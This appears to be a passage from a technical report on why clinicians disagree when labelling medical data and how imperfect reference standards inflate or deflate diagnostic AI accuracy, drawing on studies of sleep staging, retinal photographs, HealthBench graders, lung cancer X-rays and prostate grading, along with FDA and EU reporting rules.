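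After three rounds, one for each member, the panels had settled 2,876 of the disputed windows (63%). The other 1,667 (37%) remained unresolved. The next table shows some of the factors that predicted disagreement. A figure of 2 means the factor doubled the odds of disagreement.

| Factor | Odds of initial disagreement | Odds that it remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mixed people with more and less than five years' experience | 2.0 | 1.8 |
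| Some members had a frequency filter on and others did not | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Some members had rescaled the signals and others had not | 1.2 | No clear effect |
| Patient had Parkinson's disease instead of being healthy | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Brain waves contained a more complex mix of frequencies | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Some technologists disagreed partly because they were viewing the same data with different filter and scale display settings. In an early in-person session, changing the settings was sometimes enough to produce agreement. This kind of disagreement does not show whether the patient's sleep is hard to classify, and developers could reduce it by letting technologists view a case with a colleague's settings.

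The strongest predictor of an unresolved window was disagreement about whether a particular feature was present. The odds of the panel failing to agree were about 170 times higher when only some technologists cited slow brain waves in their reasons, but 94% lower when they differed over a major body movement. One explanation is that a colleague can point out an overlooked movement, much as a retina specialist can point out a missed microaneurysm, while the presence of slow waves is more a matter of degree. But the figure of 170 exaggerates the effect, because technologists who still disagree about the stage will cite different rules, and so different features.

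The share of disputed windows that were truly ambiguous could be higher or lower than 37%. Some technologists may have given in to end a discussion, and others might have agreed if they had reviewed the windows more than once. Panels with mixed experience left more windows unresolved, but the panel's experience doesn't change how ambiguous a recording is. Each patient had only one panel, so the researchers also couldn't check whether a second panel would have left the same windows unresolved. Schaekermann and colleagues quote one participant's view that panels should recognise "truly subjective cases", but identifying those cases takes more than one panel.

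### Predicting disagreement from a photograph

If doctors disagreed only because of random slips, nothing in an image would predict which cases they would disagree on. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues trained a program to predict which photographs of the retina doctors would disagree on. Doctors had graded the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and they disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist in more than 20% of cases.

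The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to a photograph would differ:

disagreement = 1 − (sum of the squared share of each grade)

If three of four doctors choose "mild" and one chooses "moderate", disagreement is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. The researchers divided the photographs into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups, and the best program distinguished them with an AUC of 0.78.

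Disagreement therefore depends substantially on the photograph, which conflicts with the assumption in simple latent class models that doctors' grades are independent given the true label. But an image can predictably divide doctors and still have a right answer. Raghu and colleagues show one photograph that every doctor graded as free of retinopathy and another whose grades varied widely. After discussion, specialists graded both as free of retinopathy.

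The program's scores also predicted, with an AUC of 0.81, where the majority of individual grades would differ from the grade specialists reached by discussion. If the specialists were right, the photographs doctors disagree on are often ones that most doctors get wrong. The specialists might also have settled some ambiguous photographs by adopting a convention, in which case the program would have learned where the convention affects the grade.

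The study also describes how missing information can be mistaken for disagreement. A developer could train a program to predict the spread of grades and calculate disagreement from that, instead of predicting disagreement directly. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but doctors who know their histories all grade the first "mild" and the second "moderate". Given only the photographs, the program would predict a 50–50 split for both, even though the doctors agree about each patient. A program trained on the disagreement itself would avoid this error. In the retinal data the difference was small, with an AUC of 0.78 for the direct method and 0.77 for the best version of the indirect one.

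### Physicians judging chatbot answers

Physicians also disagree when they judge free text. In HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians read a conversation and decide whether the chatbot's answer meets a written criterion. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians and described disagreement as "inherent in the exercise".

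Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one chatbot answer with one of 34 criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Kappa is only about 0.37, because 77% of the judgements were "met". The developers' range is lower than 78%, probably because their measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

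To find the sources of variation, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then fitted this model:

judgement = overall average + physician's leniency + how easy the criterion is to meet + remainder

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Level noise was therefore small. The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07, so a physician who is one standard deviation more lenient than average answers "met" about 7 percentage points more often. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion also had much less influence on whether physicians disagreed than on whether an answer passed, explaining 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.

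Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the unexplained 81.8% of the variance as pattern noise and occasion noise combined. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for the quality of each answer. If both physicians pass a good answer and fail a bad one, the difference between the answers adds to the unexplained variance even though the physicians agreed. The split rate gives a rough correction. Two physicians differ about 22% of the time, which implies a variance within cases of half that, or 0.11. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. About a quarter of the unexplained variance comes from differences between answers that both physicians recognised.

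### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had already tagged the conversation by the kind of uncertainty it involved. Uncertainty is "reducible" if the user left out relevant facts or phrased something unclearly, and "irreducible" if the medical question has no settled answer.

| Tag | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split compared with no uncertainty |
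|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians thus disagreed much more when information was missing, but no more than usual when the case was medically ambiguous. A second set of tags shows a similar pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases that had enough.

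The result for medical ambiguity is less surprising given that the physicians in HealthBench were judging answers rather than making diagnoses. Two physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can easily agree that a chatbot was right to say so. They might still disagree if they had to choose the treatment themselves, which is closer to what a radiologist or pathologist does when labelling an image.

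The result for missing information could also be due to the criteria physicians applied. Physicians disagreed most, on 30% of cases, in the part of HealthBench that concerns whether a chatbot seeks more context. Those criteria may be harder to apply regardless of what the user left out, and the comparison of tags does not appear to control for the criterion. The tags also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

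Most of the remaining disagreement is unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from a numerical representation of each case's text and did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.485. Predictions from simple features such as length and wording reached 0.58. They contrast this with the 0.78 for retinal photographs and suggest that disagreement is easier to predict in standardised image grading. But the retinal program used a network already trained to read such photographs, while the text predictor used a general-purpose language representation, so a more specialised program might find patterns in the text that this one missed.

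The data have two other limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every disagreement is a 1–1 tie. A single tie is weak evidence of how contested a case is, since two physicians will sometimes split even when most of their colleagues would agree. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on the 53% figure for atypia, that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance, but nobody has measured it for physicians who grade chatbots. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports repeat tests of automated graders, in which one model gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

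In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether written answers to 200 clinical questions were correct. Kappa between pairs of physicians averaged 0.61, well above the figure implied by HealthBench. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. Free text therefore doesn't always lead to low agreement, and the level of agreement may depend on what researchers ask physicians to judge.

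For factual claims, researchers can also check the text against published sources. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a project that did this for chatbot answers. Fact-checkers reviewed some disputes, and medical professionals reviewed the same ones separately. A fact-checker can show that a stated dose is wrong, but cannot settle whether a warning was too alarming. Under the classification Borgohain and Mariathas used, about 70% of HealthBench's criteria call for value judgements of this kind.

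### An experiment that would separate the causes

The evidence suggests that disagreements about images have several causes. Readers are inconsistent, especially near the boundaries between categories. Some of their disagreements disappear when a colleague points something out, but others persist. For free text, missing information is the best-supported cause, but it explains little of the disagreement.

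A single experiment could separate these causes for either kind of material. Several readers would judge the same cases twice, months apart. The second reading would include more facts about the patient for a randomly chosen half of the cases and the same information as before for the rest. Suppose any two readers differ on 30% of cases at the first reading. The table shows what would happen at the second reading if all the disagreement had one cause.

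| Cause of disagreement | One reader's two readings differ, nothing added | Two readers differ, facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day inconsistency | 30% | 30% |
| Settled differences of opinion | 0% | 30% |
| Missing information | 0% to 30% | 0% |

The bottom row gives a range because readers may fill a gap with the same assumption each time or make a new guess. Real results would mix the three rows, and comparing the two halves would show how much each cause contributes.

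Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues had pathologists read the same skin biopsies twice, at least eight months apart. Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues (2009) tested the effect of context in *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*. Ten pathologists diagnosed 99 skin lesions from slides alone, then received more information in four steps: the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the clinical diagnosis, a photograph, and a magnified photograph. The number of lesions on which all ten agreed rose from 36 to 51, and kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Most of the increase in kappa came after the pathologists learned the age, sex and location.

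Ten pathologists assessed one lesion from the leg of a 20-year-old woman. From the slide alone, three diagnosed melanoma and seven diagnosed a harmless mole. With all the information, all ten called it harmless. The missing facts clearly mattered, but the agreement doesn't prove that the ten were right. Pathologists tend to interpret some kinds of lesion as harmless in young people and as melanoma in older adults, so knowing a patient's age can lead them all to the same mistake. Ferrara and colleagues also had no comparison group that looked again without new information, so some diagnoses may have changed just because the pathologists took a second look.

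The added context must be facts about the patient, not another doctor's opinion. In a trial that Healio (2022) describes, 149 dermatopathologists diagnosed skin biopsies from 90 patients, then saw the same cases more than a year later with another doctor's diagnosis attached. The attached diagnosis swayed them, sometimes away from a correct answer, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). Even those who had said such diagnoses did not influence them at all were swayed. An experiment that added opinions would therefore raise agreement without showing that readers had lacked information.

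The full version of this test would be convenient to run on HealthBench. Researchers could take conversations in which the user left out relevant facts and write a second version of each that supplies them. The same physicians would grade the chatbot's answers to both versions, then grade its answer to the original again. If physicians still disagreed when they had all the facts, and separate panels failed to settle the same cases by discussion, those cases would be the best candidates for real ambiguity.

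## How the reference standard changes an AI's measured accuracy and what may be claimed

Whether readers disagree because of mistakes or because a case is ambiguous, developers have to score their programs against some reference standard, and errors in that standard can make the score too low or too high. The direction depends mostly on whether the AI tends to be wrong about the same patients as the reference.

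### When the AI and the reference err independently

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the reference standard is a panel of readers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The panel finds 160 of the 200, misses 40, and labels 40 of the 800 healthy patients as diseased. An AI whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90% examines the same scans, and its errors are independent of the panel's.

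| | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel positive (160 diseased, 40 healthy) | 148 | 52 | 200 |
| Panel negative (40 diseased, 760 healthy) | 112 | 688 | 800 |

The AI's measured sensitivity is 148/200, or 74%, and its specificity is 688/800, or 86%. A perfect AI would score only 80% and 95%, because each of the panel's errors would be counted as an error by the AI.

The size of the loss depends on how common the disease is. In the next table, the panel and the AI stay the same and only the prevalence changes.

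| Prevalence | AI that is truly 90% / 90% | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% / 90% | 14% / 99.8% |
| 20% | 74% / 86% | 80% / 95% |
| 50% | 85% / 76% | 94% / 83% |

*Each cell gives measured sensitivity, then measured specificity.*

At a prevalence of 1%, most of the panel's positive labels are false alarms, so an AI that correctly labels those patients healthy appears to miss most of the disease. The perfect AI looks less sensitive than the ordinary one, because the ordinary one repeats a tenth of the panel's false alarms by chance. Measured specificity is nearly right at 1%, because the panel has few cases to miss. False alarms in the reference are therefore the main risk for a developer of a screening program. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, the panel's missed cases matter more, because the AI's correct detections of those cases are counted as errors.

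### Correcting the score when the reference's error rates are known

If an earlier study has established the panel's error rates, researchers can recover the AI's true accuracy from the first table. The usual formulas come from a 1981 paper by Staquet and colleagues:

corrected sensitivity = (A × Sp − B) / (R − N × (1 − Sp))

corrected specificity = ((N − A) × Sn − C) / (N × Sn − R)

Of N patients, the panel called R positive and the AI called A positive. These include B patients whom only the AI called positive and C whom only the panel called positive. Sn and Sp are the panel's sensitivity and specificity.

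The first formula compares the panel's calls with those it would have made if everyone were healthy. If all 1,000 people had been healthy, the panel would have called 50 positive. It called 200 positive, and disease accounts for the extra 150. If the AI's 260 positives had all been healthy, the panel would have called 247 of them negative. It called 112 negative, a difference of 135, so the corrected sensitivity is 135/150, or 90%. The second formula makes the same comparison assuming everyone is ill, and gives a corrected specificity of 540/600, also 90%.

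*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to test the Staquet formulas and an alternative method that Brenner published in 1996. When errors were independent, the Staquet formulas gave accurate results at most prevalences. Brenner's method did worse than making no correction.

They also applied both methods to real data on 261 patients with HIV, using a punch biopsy (a small tissue sample) as the reference for a test of anal cells. Without correction, the cell test had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89%. The Staquet formulas raised these to 89% and 96%, while Brenner's method lowered the sensitivity to 50%. A doctor might use a test that finds nine in ten cases to rule out disease, but not one that finds half. The corrections assume that the biopsy has a sensitivity of 74% and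 a specificity of 91%, figures taken from a study of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix.

Small errors in such borrowed figures can have large effects. In the example above, suppose the panel's true specificity is 95%. If the researchers assume it is 97%, they will calculate a corrected sensitivity for the AI of 82% instead of 90%. If they assume it is 93%, they will calculate 99.8%.

The formulas can also produce impossible answers when a condition is very rare or very common. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied them to two fluorescence devices that detect decay in children's teeth, and got sensitivities of 104% and 109%. In another set of results from the same devices, the estimated prevalence was 120%. Researchers can tell that something is wrong when an answer is impossible, but they could miss an error that gives an answer between 0% and 100%.

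### When the AI and the reference make the same errors

The formulas assume that the AI's errors are independent of errors in the reference standard. This assumption is often doubtful, because a faint tumour is hard for both the AI and the panel to detect, and because many AIs were trained on labels from readers much like those on the panel.

The next table varies only how much the AI's errors overlap with the panel's. Prevalence stays at 20% and the AI's true sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, so the AI always misses 20 diseased patients and raises 80 false alarms.

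| Overlap with the panel's errors | Misses in common | False alarms in common | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 4 | 4 | 74% | 86% |
| Partial | 12 | 22 | 87% | 89% |
| As much as possible | 20 | 40 | 100% | 92.5% |

With maximum overlap the bias reverses, so the AI scores well above its true accuracy. It also appears more sensitive than a perfect AI, which still scores 80%. With partial overlap the two biases nearly cancel, so the score happens to be about right.

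Correcting for the panel's error rates makes the estimate worse when the AI's errors overlap with the panel's. In the bottom row, the formula corrects a measured sensitivity of 100% to 125%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that both correction methods performed poorly when errors were correlated, and suggested latent class models that allow for the correlation. As the tuberculosis studies showed, those models also require assumptions about which errors are correlated.

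A developer who has only the panel's labels cannot tell which row of the table applies. To find out, researchers need patients whose true condition they know from another source.

### Fifty proven lung cancers

*Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a Korean experiment that scored the same AI against proof of disease and against five standards made by experts. The AI was Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that marks possible nodules on chest X-rays. The researchers used X-rays of 50 patients whose lung cancer a pathologist had confirmed and 50 people whose CT scans were normal.

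Ten chest radiologists from seven institutions read all 100 X-rays alone, without any other information about the patients. Huh and colleagues built five standards from these readings:

- the judgement of the most experienced radiologist, who had 18 years in the field
- a majority vote of seven of the ten
- a consensus that two radiologists at one hospital reached by discussion
- a consensus that three radiologists at another hospital reached by discussion
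- a latent class model of all ten sets of readings

Another ten radiologists then read the X-rays without the AI, and again at least a month later with it.

| Reference standard | Its own accuracy against proof | AI alone | Radiologists alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof (pathology or normal CT) | – | 82.6% / 100% | 66.4% / 94.2% |
| Most experienced radiologist | 70.2% / 94.2% | 87.0% / 86.6% | 77.3% / 88.2% |
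| Majority vote of seven | 68.8% / 100% | 94.6% / 85.5% | 83.8% / 87.9% |
| Consensus of two | 62.2% / 100% | 97.5% / 83.5% | 84.6% / 84.7% |
| Consensus of three | 60.4% / 98.2% | 94.1% / 82.1% | 84.8% / 84.9% |
| Latent class model | 72.6% / 100% | 97.4% / 90.0% | 83.2% / 89.6% |

*Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.*

Every expert standard made the AI look more sensitive and less specific than it was. The majority vote had no false positives, so every X-ray it labeled positive came from a patient with cancer. If the AI's misses had been independent of the experts', the AI would have found about 82.6% of those cancers, the same share it found of all 50. It found 94.6%, so the cancers the experts missed were also harder for the AI, and leaving them out raised its measured sensitivity.

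The AI still did better than the majority vote on those harder cancers. The majority missed about 16 of the 50, and the AI found roughly nine of those 16. Since the AI flagged none of the normal X-rays, all of its "false alarms" against the majority vote were real cancers that the majority had missed. A buyer who saw only a specificity of 85.5% would wrongly conclude that the program sends healthy people for needless scans.

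Huh and colleagues suggest that both groups of radiologists tended to notice only clearly visible nodules, and that the AI has the same tendency because its developers trained it on X-rays in which experts could see the cancer.

The latent class model was the most accurate of the five standards, but it missed more than a quarter of the cancers. It also gave a worse estimate of the AI's sensitivity than the single radiologist did. The true sensitivity was 82.6%, and the estimates were 97.4% with the latent class model and 87.0% with the single radiologist. Cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed did not count against the AI, which raised its measured sensitivity. But the radiologist had also called a few healthy people positive, and the AI was marked wrong for correctly calling them negative, which partly offset the increase. A more accurate reference standard therefore doesn't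 always give a more accurate estimate of the AI's performance, because different labelling errors can partly cancel out.

The choice of standard also changed how much the AI appeared to help doctors. Measured against proof, radiologists' sensitivity rose by 6.4 percentage points and their specificity by 3.5 when they used the AI. Measured against the majority vote, sensitivity rose by 2.8 points and specificity didn't improve. When the AI helped a radiologist find a cancer that the majority had missed, the finding counted as a new false positive under the majority-vote standard.

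### How far the lung cancer results apply elsewhere

Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray. A reader who found every visible cancer and no others would score 84%, so the AI's 82.6% may be close to the limit of what the images can show. But the published results don't separate visible from invisible cancers, so the AI may also have marked some of the eight correctly and missed some visible ones. Proof of disease is the right standard for telling patients how much a clear X-ray should reassure them, but it is a harsh standard for judging how well a program reads X-rays.

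With only 50 cancers, the results are much less certain than they look. The published 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity is 81.9% to 83.3%, but it appears to describe the average of 100 resamplings of the data. An ordinary interval for 41 detections in 50 patients is about 69% to 90%. The difference between the latent class model (72.6%) and the majority vote (68.8%) is two patients, which is too few to recommend one method over the other. The gap between 82.6% and 94.6% is more convincing because the AI's score moved in the same direction under all five standards.

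The sample was also easy because the people without cancer had completely normal CT scans, with none of the old scars or harmless nodules that cause false alarms in ordinary work. The AI's specificity of 100% would therefore probably be lower in a hospital. Two of the researchers had received grants from the program's maker, though the finding that its sensitivity is overstated when measured against expert labels does not favor the maker.

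Half the people in the study had cancer, and the biases would be different in a population where 1% do. The majority vote would then miss about three cancers per 1,000 people, so even if the AI found all three, its measured specificity would barely fall. The single radiologist's labels would become almost useless for measuring sensitivity. They would include about seven real cancers and 57 false alarms per 1,000 people, so an AI that flagged only the seven real cancers would have a measured sensitivity of 11%.

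### Labels that a second panel would change

Few developers have proof for every patient. But they can ask a second panel to label the same cases, and the agreement between the panels limits how well any program can score. Suppose two panels are equally accurate, err independently, and are as likely to be wrong about a diseased patient as a healthy one. If each panel is right with probability p, they agree with each other at this rate:

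agreement between panels = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives the score that a perfect AI would get against either panel.

| Cases on which the panels agree | Score of a perfect AI | Score of an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 75% | 85% | 78% |
| 60% | 72% | 68% |

As the labels become less reproducible, both programs' scores fall and the difference between them shrinks from ten points to about four. A developer would then need many more cases to tell which program is better.

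Chest X-rays can rank low in this table. Duggan and colleagues report that for findings where Krippendorff's alpha was around 0.3, such as nodules, overall agreement was above 70%. They attribute disagreements about fractures to readers missing them, disagreements about oedema to readers using different thresholds, and disagreements about hazy areas to readers using different names for them. All three causes applied to nodules.

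High agreement between panels doesn't prove the labels are right. In the lung cancer study, a second panel of similar radiologists would probably have missed many of the same tumours, so the labels would have looked reproducible even though they left out nearly a third of the disease.

### Experts' scores on contested cases

The same limit applies within a dataset, because some cases divide readers much more than others. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects an expert's score. If the label is a majority vote and 60% of experts would choose the majority answer, another expert from the same group will match the label 60% of the time on average.

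When labels record the majority answer and 60% of experts would choose that answer on each case, an expert has about a one in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 of 100 labels. If 90% would choose it, the chance is over 99%. Both figures come from a binomial distribution, which treats each answer as having the same independent chance of matching the label. A low score can therefore come from the labels instead of the person or program taking the test.

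The results on the 500 chest X-rays discussed earlier fit this closely. When all five labelling radiologists agreed, three other radiologists matched the label 95% of the time, averaged over the findings. When the five split 3–2, the other three matched it only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Their agreement fell because the label on those images was itself so uncertain, not because they were reading less skilfully.

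Small samples make measured accuracy even less reliable. On ten cases that divide experts 60–40, an expert has a 17% chance of scoring at least 80%, and someone who guesses has a 5% chance. A good result on a dozen contested scans is therefore very weak evidence that an AI is accurate.

Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 German mammograms that two doctors had read, with a further decision when they disagreed. A simulated doctor matched the labels on every undisputed mammogram and on 67% of the disputed ones. This is weaker evidence than the X-ray results because the simulation picked at random from the opinions that had produced each label, so by design it matched every unanimous label and about two in three of the others. Still, a third reader's deciding vote doesn't make a label certain, because a different third reader might have decided the other way.

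One recommendation is to report results separately for each level of expert agreement whenever a program's overall score is below 80%. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and it can mislead when a finding is rare. On the 162 X-rays where all five radiologists agreed about whether the heart was enlarged, Gemini 3 had an accuracy of 91%, which is above the cut-off. Only about six of the 162 showed an enlarged heart, so a program that answered "normal" every time would have scored 96%. Developers would do better to separate the results whatever the overall score, and to state how many positive cases there are at each level of agreement.

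### Rankings in a prostate cancer contest

In the Gleason 2019 contest, teams submitted programs to grade prostate cancer, and the organisers ranked the programs by how well they matched a consensus of pathologists. Pathologists grade the patterns of glands in a tissue sample from 1 to 5, then add the grades of the two most common patterns to get a Gleason score. Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker examined the contest's 244 training samples in *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*. Three to six pathologists had outlined and graded the glands in each sample, producing 1,171 annotated maps in total.

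About 15% of the maps had an obvious mistake. The pathologist had not quite closed an outline, so the software treated a graded gland as background. Most of these maps came from one pathologist. The organisers never published the individual maps for the test samples, so outsiders cannot check whether the same mistake affected the contest's results.

The organisers combined the maps with STAPLE, which weights readers by their estimated accuracy. Foucart and colleagues removed the faulty maps and compared STAPLE with a majority vote. They also scored each pathologist against a STAPLE consensus of the other pathologists. The table gives each pathologist's kappa against each of the three consensus versions.

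| Pathologist | Maps | STAPLE | Majority vote | STAPLE without own maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 186 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 235 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 244 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Pathologists 3 and 5 score the same under STAPLE, but pathologist 3 scores clearly higher when each pathologist is compared with a consensus that excludes their own maps. Pathologist 6 drops from 0.67 to 0.46. This matters when comparing programs with people, because a program's maps never contribute to the consensus. A program that scores 0.60 appears worse than four of the six pathologists in the STAPLE column, but better than all but one in the last column.

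The rule for turning a map into a score had an even larger effect. Suppose most of a sample is grade 4 and a small area is grade 3. If the small area counts, the score is 4 + 3 = 7. If researchers ignore any pattern that covers less than half the area of the main one, the score is 4 + 4 = 8. Switching to the second rule raised pathologist 5's average agreement with colleagues from a kappa of 0.36 to 0.54, even though the maps themselves did not change. The contest's published description didn't give a clear rule.

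Foucart and colleagues tested the pathologists' rankings, not the competing programs', so we can only infer that the contest could have had a different winner. They cite an earlier analysis of 150 biomedical imaging contests in which the programs' order did change with the measure and with how organisers combined the experts' answers. Other teams have since chosen their own reference for the Gleason samples, and one used only the labels from pathologist 1, who agreed least with the others.

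### What a claim about accuracy should state

The software's result against the majority vote in the Korean study could naturally be summarized as "The software detects lung cancer with 95% sensitivity." A fuller summary is less impressive, but a hospital can use it: "On 100 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, the software flagged 95% of those that most of a panel of seven chest radiologists had called positive. The panel had found 69% of the cancers."

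Anyone making a claim about an AI's accuracy should first state who set the reference standard and what they could see. Seven specialists with only the X-ray will produce different labels from two who also have the CT scan. Whether the specialists saw the AI's output matters just as much.

Readers also need to know how the experts resolved their disagreements and how many cases the researchers dropped because nobody could resolve them. In the trial of the infection test TriVerity, the dropped cases were a large share of the patients. The Gleason samples show that a claim should describe the scoring rule as well as the vote.

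Agreement among the readers should be calculated from their first, independent readings, separately for each finding. A single average over six findings on a chest X-ray would hide how much agreement differs between fractures and nodules. If a second panel has labelled some of the cases, its agreement with the first panel is even more informative.

Finally, the claim should include separate results for clear and contested cases. A program that matches experts on clear cases but falls to 60% on contested ones may be as good as the labels allow. A program that gets 75% on both, as Gemini 3 nearly did with tubes and pacemakers, has a problem with clear cases that an overall score can hide. If there are too few cases to divide into groups, Stutz and colleagues' uncertainty-adjusted scores are an alternative.

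### What the FDA recommends

American guidance has distinguished accuracy from agreement for almost 20 years. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) is not binding, but it remains in force and applies to tests with two possible results. It recommends a different approach for each of four situations:

1. Where a reference standard exists and every patient can have it, the developer measures the new test's sensitivity and specificity against it.
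2. Where giving it to everyone is impractical, the developer uses it on some patients and adjusts the estimates for verification bias.
3. Where there is none, an expert panel may be able to construct one from clinical criteria and other tests.
4. Where that is impossible too, the developer reports agreement with another method.

In the fourth situation, the developer does the same calculation but calls the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. In the opening example, the AI's positive percent agreement with the panel would be 74%, because it flagged 148 of the panel's 200 positives. In the other direction, the figure would be 57%, because the panel flagged only 148 of the AI's 260 positives. FDA therefore asks developers to state which calculation they did, and warns that two tests can agree well and both be wrong. Mermel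 applies the same rule to AI.

The change of name is useful, but a developer can easily avoid it if doctors and regulators accept a panel's majority vote as a reference standard. The developer may then report "sensitivity" against that vote, which in the Korean study differed from sensitivity against proof by 12 percentage points. However, under the guidance, a panel that constructs a standard should work independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a sample, and the product's label should describe the standard clearly.

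The guidance pays special attention to discrepant resolution, in which researchers recheck only the patients on whom the new test and the reference differ. In the opening example, suppose a flawless second test settles the 164 disputed cases. The AI's measured sensitivity rises from 74% to 92% and its specificity from 86% to 90.5%. Both are slightly above the true values because nobody rechecks the eight patients about whom the AI and the panel were both wrong. If their errors overlap as much as possible, there are 60 such patients, and the AI's measured sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 95%. The pulmonary embolism study described at the start had a milder form of this problem, since disagreement with the software was one of the triggers for further discussion. The guidance's remedy is to recheck a random sample of the undisputed cases too, and to adjust the estimates accordingly.

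The guidance's definition of a reference standard allows only two groups of patients, those with the condition and those without it. A soft label such as "60% melanoma" doesn't fit this definition, so a developer who believes the correct label is the spread of clinicians' opinions would still have to choose a cut-off or discuss another design with the agency.

Newer guidance for AI is still unfinished. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft on managing AI devices over their lifetime, and MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency planned to issue a final version. The FDA has placed the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, the second tier of priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's plans for the 2027 fiscal year include AI.

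### European law and reporting checklists

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs approval from an outside certification body. The developer of a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use, and explain in the technical documentation how the data were labelled. Training and test data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Act doesn't define an error for cases on which qualified readers disagree, so a developer could comply by using a majority vote, a panel discussion or a biopsy to label them, and the same program could have a different measured accuracy under each method.

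Two checklists for research papers cover the reference standard in more detail. One, STARD-AI, was published in 2025 and extends an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Researchers who follow it should describe the reference standard fully enough for others to repeat it, justify the choice if there were alternatives, say whether the people who applied it knew the AI's results, and explain how they handled cases in which it gave no clear answer.

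CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, calls for more detail about the readers, including their qualifications, the variability between and within readers, and how their differences were resolved. Its 2024 update also recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth". A paper can satisfy both checklists and still report only an overall accuracy figure, without showing how the program did on the cases where readers disagreed.

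These rules all fit a program that outputs "cancer" or "no cancer" better than one that writes a report or answers a patient's question. Positive percent agreement can be calculated only when results can be counted as positive, and two radiologists can correctly describe the same scan in different words. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before they go on sale.

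## What a model should be trained on when readers disagree

The best labels for training a model may not be the best for testing it. A model can learn a correct pattern from many flawed labels, but every flawed test label distorts its score.

Suppose five dermatologists examine a photograph of a skin lesion and two suspect cancer. A developer could train a model on any of six targets.

| Target | Label for this lesion | What the model learns to predict |
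|---|---|---|
| One reader's label | "Cancer" or "benign", depending on the reader | That reader's answer |
| Majority vote | "Benign" | The more popular answer |
| Adjudicated label | Whatever the five agree on after discussion | The panel's decision |
| Soft label | 40% cancer | The share of readers who suspect cancer |
| Separate output for each reader | Two "cancer" and three "benign" | How each reader would answer |
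| Outcome | The result of a biopsy or of follow-up | What the patient turns out to have |

### Why soft and majority labels lead to different probabilities

The training algorithm works by reducing the model's loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Diagnostic models commonly use cross-entropy loss. If the label gives a probability of cancer s and the model gives p, then:

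loss = −s × log(p) − (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss shows which way the algorithm will move p:

slope = (p − s) / (p × (1 − p))

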